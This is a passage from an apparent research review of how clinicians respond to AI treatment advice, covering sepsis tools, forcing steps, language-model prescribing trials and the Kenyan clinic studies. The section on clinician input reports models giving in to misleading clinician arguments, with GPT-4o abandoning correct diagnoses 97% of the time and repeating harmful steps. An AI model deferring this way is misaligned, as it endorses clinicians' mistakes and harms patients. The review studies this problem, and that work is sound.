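The size of the error is still the most convincing of the three explanations for the high rate of stopping, because it is the only one supported by a comparison within the ward experiment. If this explanation is right, physicians were best at catching the errors that software could most easily prevent. For example, a simple limit could block a recommendation of the maximum vasopressor dose for anyone with high blood pressure before a physician saw it.

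Training a model to avoid such doses is less dependable than blocking them. In their 2022 analysis, Festor and colleagues found that the original AI Clinician recommended one of the four hazardous actions in 2.0% of instances, compared with 2.2% for human clinicians. After they retrained it with a penalty for those actions, the rate fell only to 1.9%. This supports Zhao's argument for excluding dangerous treatments. The ward experiment did not test moderate errors, which physicians would still have to catch after software removed the extreme doses.

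## Changing the form of the advice

Besides adding explanations, designers can change how the advice appears. They can show one recommendation or several, warn against bad treatments, hold the advice back until the clinician has decided, or flag advice that looks doubtful. Researchers have tried all of these, though often with people who are not clinicians.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

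In their 2026 sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared three formats. The participants were 228 US critical care physicians, more than nine in ten of whom had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each made decisions about four to six complex cases, choosing a plan of fluids and vasopressors for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format:

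- a recommended treatment, which was the plan with the lowest predicted risk of death
- options to consider, which were two or three plans with a low predicted risk
- options to avoid, which were the one to three plans with the highest predicted risk

Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case without advice, and these decisions form the baseline.

The advice came from a real model, which finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by treatment, and calculates the share of patients in each group who died. The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 other patients and estimated that its choices were better overall than those of the treating clinicians. It lost this advantage in some kinds of complex case, such as those of patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers built the experiment around complex cases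 because clinicians most want help with those, so the physicians often saw poor advice.

Five sepsis experts, who did not see the model's output, rated every possible plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. For 28 of the 88 plans, the experts' ratings were more than three points apart, and they agreed on a score through discussion.

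| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format significantly changed the quality of physicians' choices compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close. Physicians made significantly better choices when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians by leaving more of the reasoning to them.

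The percentages make this result look more secure than it is. The researchers had planned to analyse the full 1-to-7 ratings, but made the share of optimal choices their main measure because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, showing a single recommendation still worked better than showing options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The study also used only six cases, and a different selection might have favoured a different format.

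### Advice adaptation

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, although the recommendation was optimal in only about a third of cases. The recommendation did influence them, since they chose the exact plan recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

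The improvement came from physicians who chose a plan close to the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid and called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one treatment and was one step away on the other. The grid below shows the plans adjacent to one of the software's recommendations, which was to stop both fluids and vasopressors.

| | Diuretic (removes fluid) | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
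|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent | |
| **One vasopressor** | | Adjacent | | |
| **Several vasopressors** | | | | |

When the recommendation was good, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, apparently because many switched to the recommended plan. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the contrast between good and poor advice was. With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

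Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think an unexpected recommendation prompts physicians to reassess the patient and then move towards the advice without fully accepting it. One physician reported thinking longer because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

In one case, Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with sepsis from a kidney infection, had dangerously low blood pressure (71/53). But more fluid was risky because she had already received a litre and was slightly breathless, with faint crackles in her lungs. When physicians saw a recommendation, the share who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work rose by 24 percentage points. The software could not have proposed this plan, because none of its 12 options was conditional.

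However, physicians may not have recognised which recommendations were poor. Without advice, nearly half chose a plan adjacent to the good recommendations, but only a quarter chose one adjacent to the poor ones. If every recommendation moved physicians' choices about one step closer to it, many would choose the good plans but stop one step short of the poor ones. The pattern would be much the same even if they could not tell good advice from bad.

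This explanation also fits the simulated ward, where physicians moved a similar share of the way towards the recommended dose whether it was safe or unsafe. Moving part of the way helps if the best plan lies between the physician's own plan and the advice, but does harm if the advice is dangerous.

Counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss these partial changes. This is a good reason to look beyond such measures, as Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argued in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025).

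### Why more options did not protect physicians

Physicians shown a list of options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice. The increase did not depend significantly on whether the list was good. Some physicians found it confusing to see opposite treatments recommended with similar confidence.

Showing physicians which options to avoid had little effect, mostly because they rarely chose those plans anyway. But when the software warned against a plan that the experts rated highly, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so a mistaken warning can also do harm. In written comments, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

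Listing several options can be useful when all of them are sound. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two scenarios, including one about a patient with back pain who wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. An alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. When the alert named one drug, 30.5% of physicians switched to it, compared with 56.4% who switched to a suggested drug when it named two or more. Three or four alternatives worked no better than two.

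The size of this effect is uncertain because the groups differed more than random assignment would normally produce (58% of those who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of those who saw several). The experiment also tested only appropriate alternatives, so it shows how to make good advice more persuasive, but listing several alternatives might make bad advice more persuasive too.

### Antibiotic switching and explanations on request

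Another approach is to keep the main screen simple and let clinicians open an explanation if they want one, as prescribers often request in interviews. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports a test of this design with 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. Each clinician read 12 vignettes about patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether to switch each patient to oral ones, for a total of 504 decisions.

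For some vignettes, clinicians saw only the patient's data and the national guidance on switching. For others, they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from software that applied the guidelines. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. They could still identify and ignore incorrect advice, and the tool did not slow them down. For most vignettes, they made similar choices with and without the AI. But only about 21 clinicians saw each version of a vignette, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shift towards a wrong answer.

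Where there was a significant difference, the tool made clinicians less willing to switch, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). If half of unaided clinicians would switch a patient, this ratio means that about 12% would do so with the tool. The clearest case was a vignette in which the AI and the guideline software both advised against switching, and the patient's real clinicians had also decided against it. Most unaided clinicians chose to switch this patient, but most with the tool did not.

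The clinicians in the antibiotic experiment read the explanations so rarely that the explanations can hardly account for their resistance to wrong advice. They more plausibly resisted it because they had the national guidance in front of them and could check the AI against it, whereas the participants in the antidepressant experiment had to rely on their own knowledge. The antibiotic experiment did not test this directly, because every clinician had the guidance.

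### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions and makes a person think. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar steps would reduce over-reliance on AI.

The 199 participants were members of the public, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence level when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing steps:

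- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer first, and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The table shows the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
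| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with no AI. The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so a delay may work about as well as making people commit to an answer.

Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing steps reduced the benefit of correct suggestions. By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy with correct suggestions was about 72% when they appeared immediately and 67% after a forcing step. On these figures, forcing steps raise overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time and lower it slightly if the AI is right more often. The difference between 72% and 67% could be chance, so 79% is not a reliable threshold. But it is plausible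 that forcing steps are less useful when the AI is more accurate, because people who resist advice more strongly will reject some good advice too.

These results make it more likely that choosing a dose first helped physicians in the simulated ward recognise dangerous recommendations. But experienced physicians judging extreme doses may behave very differently from members of the public looking at photographs of food.

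### Time pressure

Clinicians often have to decide quickly, and forcing steps take time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, again with members of the public, in two groups of 159 and 316. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

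In the first experiment, participants who saw the advice immediately took an average of 39 seconds per puzzle when there were timers on the screen. They followed wrong or second-best advice 56% of the time. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice took 56 seconds and followed such advice 42% of the time. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In the second experiment, the researchers showed timers to only some participants. Among those with timers, people who saw the advice immediately were significantly faster than those who answered first and significantly more likely to over-rely on the advice, but again about as accurate. Without timers, the formats did not differ significantly. Answering first therefore reduced over-reliance most clearly when people were in a hurry, which is also when clinicians would find it hardest to make time for that step.

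Participants who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. A tool could in principle identify such users and slow only them down, although clinicians might not like being singled out.

### A test with trauma clinicians

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool on clinicians under time pressure. They recruited 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems, all trained to treat severe injuries, and analysed the decisions of 34. Each clinician listened to 12 simulated reports about injured children, averaging about 90 seconds, and had 30 seconds after each report to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

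Clinicians had no support for some cases and a display that summarised the findings as they came in for others. For a third set, the display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had ended, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong. Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

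The recommendations may not have caused much of the improvement in accuracy. In about a third of the decisions that had a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers that clinicians chose while the report was still playing were correct 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with only the summary, even though the display was identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because some clinicians in cases with recommendations later corrected wrong early answers, so those early answers were not counted as final. But there were too few corrections to explain the whole gap, so chance probably contributed.

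The clinicians seldom changed an answer once they had given it. They corrected only 15 of the 66 wrong answers that were followed by a correct recommendation, and abandoned only two of the 31 right answers that were followed by an incorrect one. Deciding first seems to have protected them well from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from most of the good advice. The numbers are small, and the clinicians were not randomly assigned to decide early, so those who did may simply have been more certain.

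Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier experiments with non-experts that might explain this. Under time pressure, people tend to stay close to whichever came first, the advice or their own answer.

### Weighing protection against time and annoyance

The benefit of a forcing step depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the step takes 17 extra seconds, as in the alien puzzles, and lowers the chance of following a wrong recommendation by 16 percentage points, as in the meal experiment. If one recommendation in four is wrong, the step prevents one such error in every 25 decisions and adds about seven minutes of work over those decisions. If one in 100 is wrong, preventing one error takes 625 decisions and adds about three hours.

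Spending three hours of clinicians' time is reasonable to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to avoid a slightly inferior antidepressant. The calculation combines two experiments on members of the public and leaves out the good advice that people reject, so it shows only how quickly the time needed to prevent each error grows as errors become rarer.

Users may also dislike the extra work. Participants in the meal experiment found the versions with forcing steps significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but were not significantly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78). A clinician who faces the same delay 30 times a day may be less patient than a paid volunteer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked a tool that prompted them to justify some of their decisions, because it added steps to their work. *Who Does What*, a paper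 on the roles people give language models, cites evidence that forcing steps can even make automation bias worse.

### Flagging doubtful advice

A more efficient approach is to slow clinicians down only when the advice is likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians made diagnoses in six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a language model. In three of the vignettes, the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors.

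Half the vignettes therefore contained recommendations that could mislead physicians. To help physicians spot these, the researchers randomly assigned one group to see how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

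Unlike the explanations in the antidepressant experiment, the traffic light gave physicians new evidence about whether a particular recommendation was right. That may be why it worked. However, the trial tested diagnosis rather than prescribing, and its results don't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. In the meal experiment, the AI's own confidence level did not significantly improve on an explanation alone.

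If the other models make the same mistake as the first, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation, and clinicians may trust it more than they would have without the light. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar problem when 240 members of the public judged the prices of used cars. Participants who saw that an AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the written specifications followed its advice more often. But the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing this did not change people's decisions.

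Before relying on such a flag, a hospital could test it on past recommendations that specialists know to be dangerous and count how many get a green light.

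## Language models as advisers on treatment

Most of the tools described so far produce a fixed kind of output, such as a ranking of ten treatments or a dose. A language model such as ChatGPT works with text. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to give helpful answers. A clinician can describe a patient in ordinary words, get a recommended drug and dose with reasons, and then ask why a different drug would not be better. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians already use language models.

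Clinicians can question a language model about its advice, which should make the advice easier to check, but the model can write equally fluent reasons for good and bad advice. Its answers also depend partly on what clinicians have told it, including their own opinions, whereas a tool that ranks drugs from a patient's data gives the same list whatever the clinician thinks.

### Early tests on antidepressant and bipolar vignettes

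In 2023, researchers gave the language model GPT-4 ten vignettes about antidepressant treatment, five times each, and compared its answers with expert consensus. In 38 of the 50 runs (76%), its top choices included at least one drug that the experts considered optimal. But in 24 runs (48%), it rated at least one drug as optimal or good when the experts considered it poor or contraindicated.

GPT-4 often recommended a very good drug and a bad one together. Its reasons would not have helped a clinician much in telling them apart, because it cited the same rules of thumb that competent prescribers use, such as avoiding drugs that had already failed. Asking again would seldom have helped either, because 10 of the 12 runs that missed every optimal drug came from the same two vignettes.

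An obvious remedy is to give the model a treatment guideline. Researchers tried this in the 2024 study of bipolar depression mentioned earlier. They added an excerpt from US Veterans Administration guidelines to the instructions for a later version of GPT-4, and asked it for the five best treatments for each of 50 vignettes. They also tested the model without the excerpt, and surveyed 27 community clinicians, ten of them psychiatrists.

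| Who chose | First choice matched the experts' | Top five included a poor or contraindicated drug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with guidelines | 50.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 without guidelines | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| Community clinicians | 23.0% | 22.0% |

The guidelines doubled the model's agreement with the experts but did not reduce its dangerous suggestions. Such suggestions were rarer than in the 2023 test. The researchers credit the guideline text for this, but the model made just as few without it, so the newer version of GPT-4 or the different vignettes are more likely explanations. In the later study of treatment-resistant depression, a much smaller model given a guideline summary made no dangerous suggestions.

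The experts were also a shaky standard. Agreement between pairs of them, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from only 0.10 to 0.22.

### What newer models get right and wrong

Both versions of GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, which do well when a prescribing question has a clear answer. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compared language models with pharmacists on multiple-choice questions about reviewing prescriptions. The best model, Grok 4, answered 94.1% correctly, compared with 83.3 to 90.2% for the groups of pharmacists. The weakest models scored below 60%.

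Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, including starting particular drugs, by how much they would help or harm the patient. The systems were 20 language models, including some from 2026, and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

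More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. This makes human oversight harder, because a clinician can check each recommendation on a list but has to know the case well to notice that one is missing.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded what 41 models recommended for 19 psychiatric vignettes, including one about moderate depression. They also had 29 of the models rate lists of treatments, including 139 psychiatric drugs, and compared these ratings with the models' recommendations when asked an open question. They set no right answers, because experts disagree about so many of them.

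The models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often named options whose rating as a first choice was below zero, usually with conditions attached. These answers may be consistent, since a drug can be a poor first choice but a reasonable fourth. The conditions therefore matter, and a hurried clinician may remember the drug but forget them.

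### Physicians revising their decisions

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians would change their minds after reading a language model's advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and saw the patient's heart tracing. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man play the patient, and the other half saw a Black woman perform the same script.

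The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone read the same prepared response. For the other two, which were about treatment, they typed their own questions into ChatGPT.

The average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, so the advice showed no sign of introducing or worsening bias.

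Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. They initially did better on the treatment questions (48 to 84% correct) and gained less from the advice.

These physicians responded much more to good advice than the clinicians choosing antidepressants did. The questions had answers backed by published evidence, which may have made the advice easier to accept. But the experiment had only one patient, and it did not test whether physicians would have rejected bad advice. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

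ChatGPT's advice was less stable than it appeared in the experiment. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days, which was one of the wrong answers to the first question. A physician who had learned to trust the earlier version would have had no warning of the change. Flathers and colleagues cite evidence that a model's recommendations for depression can change even when the model and prompt stay the same.

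In a larger randomised experiment with a much newer model, Wu and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to each write management plans for six of their consultation cases. The physicians handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources.

Even so, physicians with AI scored lower than the leading models alone, often because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included these, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the model's. Under-reliance therefore lowered performance here, as it did in the antidepressant experiment.

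Physicians also asked the model few questions. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and longer conversations did not predict better plans.

Less experienced clinicians may benefit most from a language model's advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, physicians decided how to treat stroke patients. With a language model's support, the share of correct decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among nonspecialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. These results are promising for primary care, where many antidepressant prescribers are not specialists, if the advice is good.

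### Advice with deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the effects of bad advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

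Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

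These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the vignettes with sound advice, and those vignettes were no easier than the rest, physicians given wrong advice still found the right diagnosis about 62% of the time.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. The 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the benefit of correct advice. The equivalent comparison in the antidepressant experiment is between correct and incorrect recommendations.

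The task was also diagnosis rather than prescribing, so the size of the effect may not carry over. A physician facing unfamiliar symptoms may have no diagnosis in mind to weigh against a well-argued wrong one, whereas most prescribers already have drugs they prefer.

Language models may not help physicians equally with diagnosis and treatment. Goh and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients.

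The timing of the advice also seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if they saw its explanation first.

Fluent writing could plausibly make automation bias worse, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. A direct test would show some clinicians only the name of a wrong drug and show others the same name with a persuasive argument for it. The antidepressant experiment made a similar comparison using short explanations and found no significant difference.

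### When the clinician influences the model

One physician in the chest pain experiment told ChatGPT they believed the drug nifedipine was contraindicated and asked whether this was correct. Clinicians naturally consult colleagues this way, but in doing so with a model they also reveal which answer they expect.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such hints in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions, on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version first analysed the case alone, then analysed it again after being given a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and told to carry out its own analysis.

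The clinician's reasoning was expert in some runs and misleading in others. The misleading reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them harmful.

Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, although some of this gain may have come from copying the expert's list. Misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the drop for GPT-4o was 29.8 points.

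The models also repeated harmful suggestions when the researchers ran each case 20 times. On average, they repeated 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm, and 32% of those that could cause death, in at least one run, but only 9.7% and 5.3%, respectively, appeared in more than half of the runs. Asking a model several times and keeping only the recommendations that recur would therefore remove most of these harmful steps, but in the experiment it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

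Lopez and colleagues then had simulated clinicians argue with the models. When the model had the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o switched 97% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning switched 6 to 7% of the time. When the model was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always switched, but GPT-5 did so only 26 to 28% of the time. A hospital that chooses a model because clinicians rarely talk it out of a correct diagnosis may find that they also struggle to correct its mistakes.

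### Why this weakens the second check

Human oversight of a language model is attractive partly because the clinician and the model seem able to catch each other's errors. This works best when they make mistakes on different cases.

Even a little influence from the clinician can undo much of the benefit of having a model check prescriptions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a clinician makes ten dangerous errors in every 1,000 prescriptions, and a model working independently would catch nine of them. If the clinician describes the plan first and this leads the model to go along with four of the errors, four get through instead of one. In each case, the clinician has what looks like a second opinion in favour of the mistake.

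The clinician's initial view may not be independent, for example if it came from a patient who consulted a chatbot before the visit.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study in which a language model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before sharing the clinician's. But a clinician who reads the model's answer first may defer to it. It might be better for the clinician to write down a choice first, without showing it to the model, and then compare the two answers. This takes extra time and does not suit software that checks prescriptions clinicians have already written.

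A simpler option is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested statements of uncertainty and similar prompts on three models. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal steps, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Software would probably have to add such a statement automatically, because clinicians who are confidently wrong will not think to type it.

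The exact rates may not apply to prescribing, because the cases were diagnostic puzzles, the clinicians were simulated, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But the clinicians' mistakes affected recommended actions as well as diagnoses, and there is little reason to expect a model to repeat a clinician's mistaken plan for tests but ignore a mistaken choice of drug.

### Prescribing with a language model in Kenyan clinics

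Almost no research on language models in psychiatry has examined real prescribing. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 14 studies of clinical decision support. Thirteen used vignettes, and one was a simulated training exercise. The closest evidence comes from general primary care in Kenya, where clinics run by the company Penda Health built GPT-4o into their medical records. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and prescribe independently.

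*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked a large language model for advice. Physicians on the review panel judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate medication. The clinicians' final notes at least partly reflected 67 of these 115 (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes.

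Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice more often than good advice, but the comparison is probably unfair. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow that advice without changing their plan, whereas following good advice meant changing it. These cases also closely resemble the steering in Lopez and colleagues' simulations, in which GPT-4o was among the most easily influenced models.

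In a randomised trial that followed in 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which read their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports no significant difference between the groups in treatment failure within 14 days among the 9,691 patients enrolled.

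The study found no significant effect on the prescribing outcomes either. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.55, so the tool could have made prescribing considerably better or worse. Reviewers rated the treatment plans of clinicians with the tool as more appropriate (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). However, they judged the plans from written records, and clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the records may have improved more than the care.

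The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. They considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

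## What prescribers say about these tools

Asking clinicians what they think of a tool is much easier than measuring how it affects their decisions, but their opinions can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the antidepressant experiment, incorrect advice worsened clinicians' choices but left their confidence about the same. In the on-screen sepsis experiment, doctors' usefulness ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Opinions still matter, because clinicians who dislike a tool may never open it.

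### Identical advice with different labels

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether psychiatrists judge advice differently when they think it comes from AI. The 83 participants came mostly from one large Canadian psychiatric hospital, and 48 of them were residents (doctors training in the specialty). They read notes from four visits by Jane Smith, a fictional patient with depression and social anxiety. For each visit, they also saw a summary of the note and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that Jane's own psychiatrist had written the same text.

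Two of the four recommendations went against clinical guidelines. At the second visit, for example, Jane was improving on her medication, but the recommendation was to lower the dose. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane. The table shows the average ratings.

| Recommendation | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a psychiatrist's |
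|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Incorrect | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The AI label significantly lowered ratings of correct recommendations but not of incorrect ones. It also lowered ratings of both good and bad summaries. The researchers had expected the label to raise ratings.

If psychiatrists prescribed in line with these ratings, the AI label would make them more likely to reject good advice but no more likely to reject bad advice. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the test of whether the label mattered more for correct recommendations was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and ratings of incorrect recommendations were already so low that the label could hardly lower them further. Preferring the psychiatrist's advice may also have been sensible, because someone who had treated Jane would know things about her that the notes left out.

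Maslej and colleagues did not ask participants what they would prescribe, so the experiment cannot show whether the label would affect treatment.

Only six of the 74 people who finished Maslej and colleagues' study (8%) put their familiarity with AI in the top two of five categories, compared with 44% of participants in the antidepressant experiment. Maslej and colleagues recruited mainly by hospital email and required an institutional address. The two groups differed in country and seniority, but the gap is another reason to suspect that some of the people recruited through social media for the antidepressant experiment answered carelessly, which could help explain its puzzling familiarity result.

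In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each participant got accurate advice for six patients and inaccurate advice for two, labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

The radiologists rated advice lower when it carried the AI label, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Both they and the other physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment using the same materials, in which the AI label barely affected ratings but physicians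 diagnosed more accurately when they saw it. We therefore can't tell from Maslej and colleagues' ratings whether psychiatrists would follow advice from an AI less often than advice from a colleague.

### What primary care clinicians asked for

In two studies, Jacobs and colleagues interviewed a total of 14 primary care clinicians at a US academic medical centre about what they would want from a tool for choosing antidepressants. Ten discussed a rough prototype in the first study. The researchers then redesigned it and showed the new version to eight clinicians, four of them from the first study.

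The first prototype showed a patient's predicted chance of staying on the same drug for three months, their risk of stopping treatment early, and a chart of the record entries that contributed most to each prediction. It also used prescribing rules to recommend drugs, such as favouring bupropion for poor concentration.

The clinicians wanted to choose the drug together with the patient. Medical records don't show whether a patient would rather risk weight gain or sexual problems, so the clinicians asked for a way to enter such preferences. Some wanted to show patients the screen.

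The prescribers also wanted predictions they could act on. For a patient who was likely to drop out, they could arrange an earlier appointment, ask a pharmacist to phone or add behavioural therapy. They were less sure what to do with a prediction that a patient would stay on a drug. One worried that a patient labelled stable by the tool might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch.

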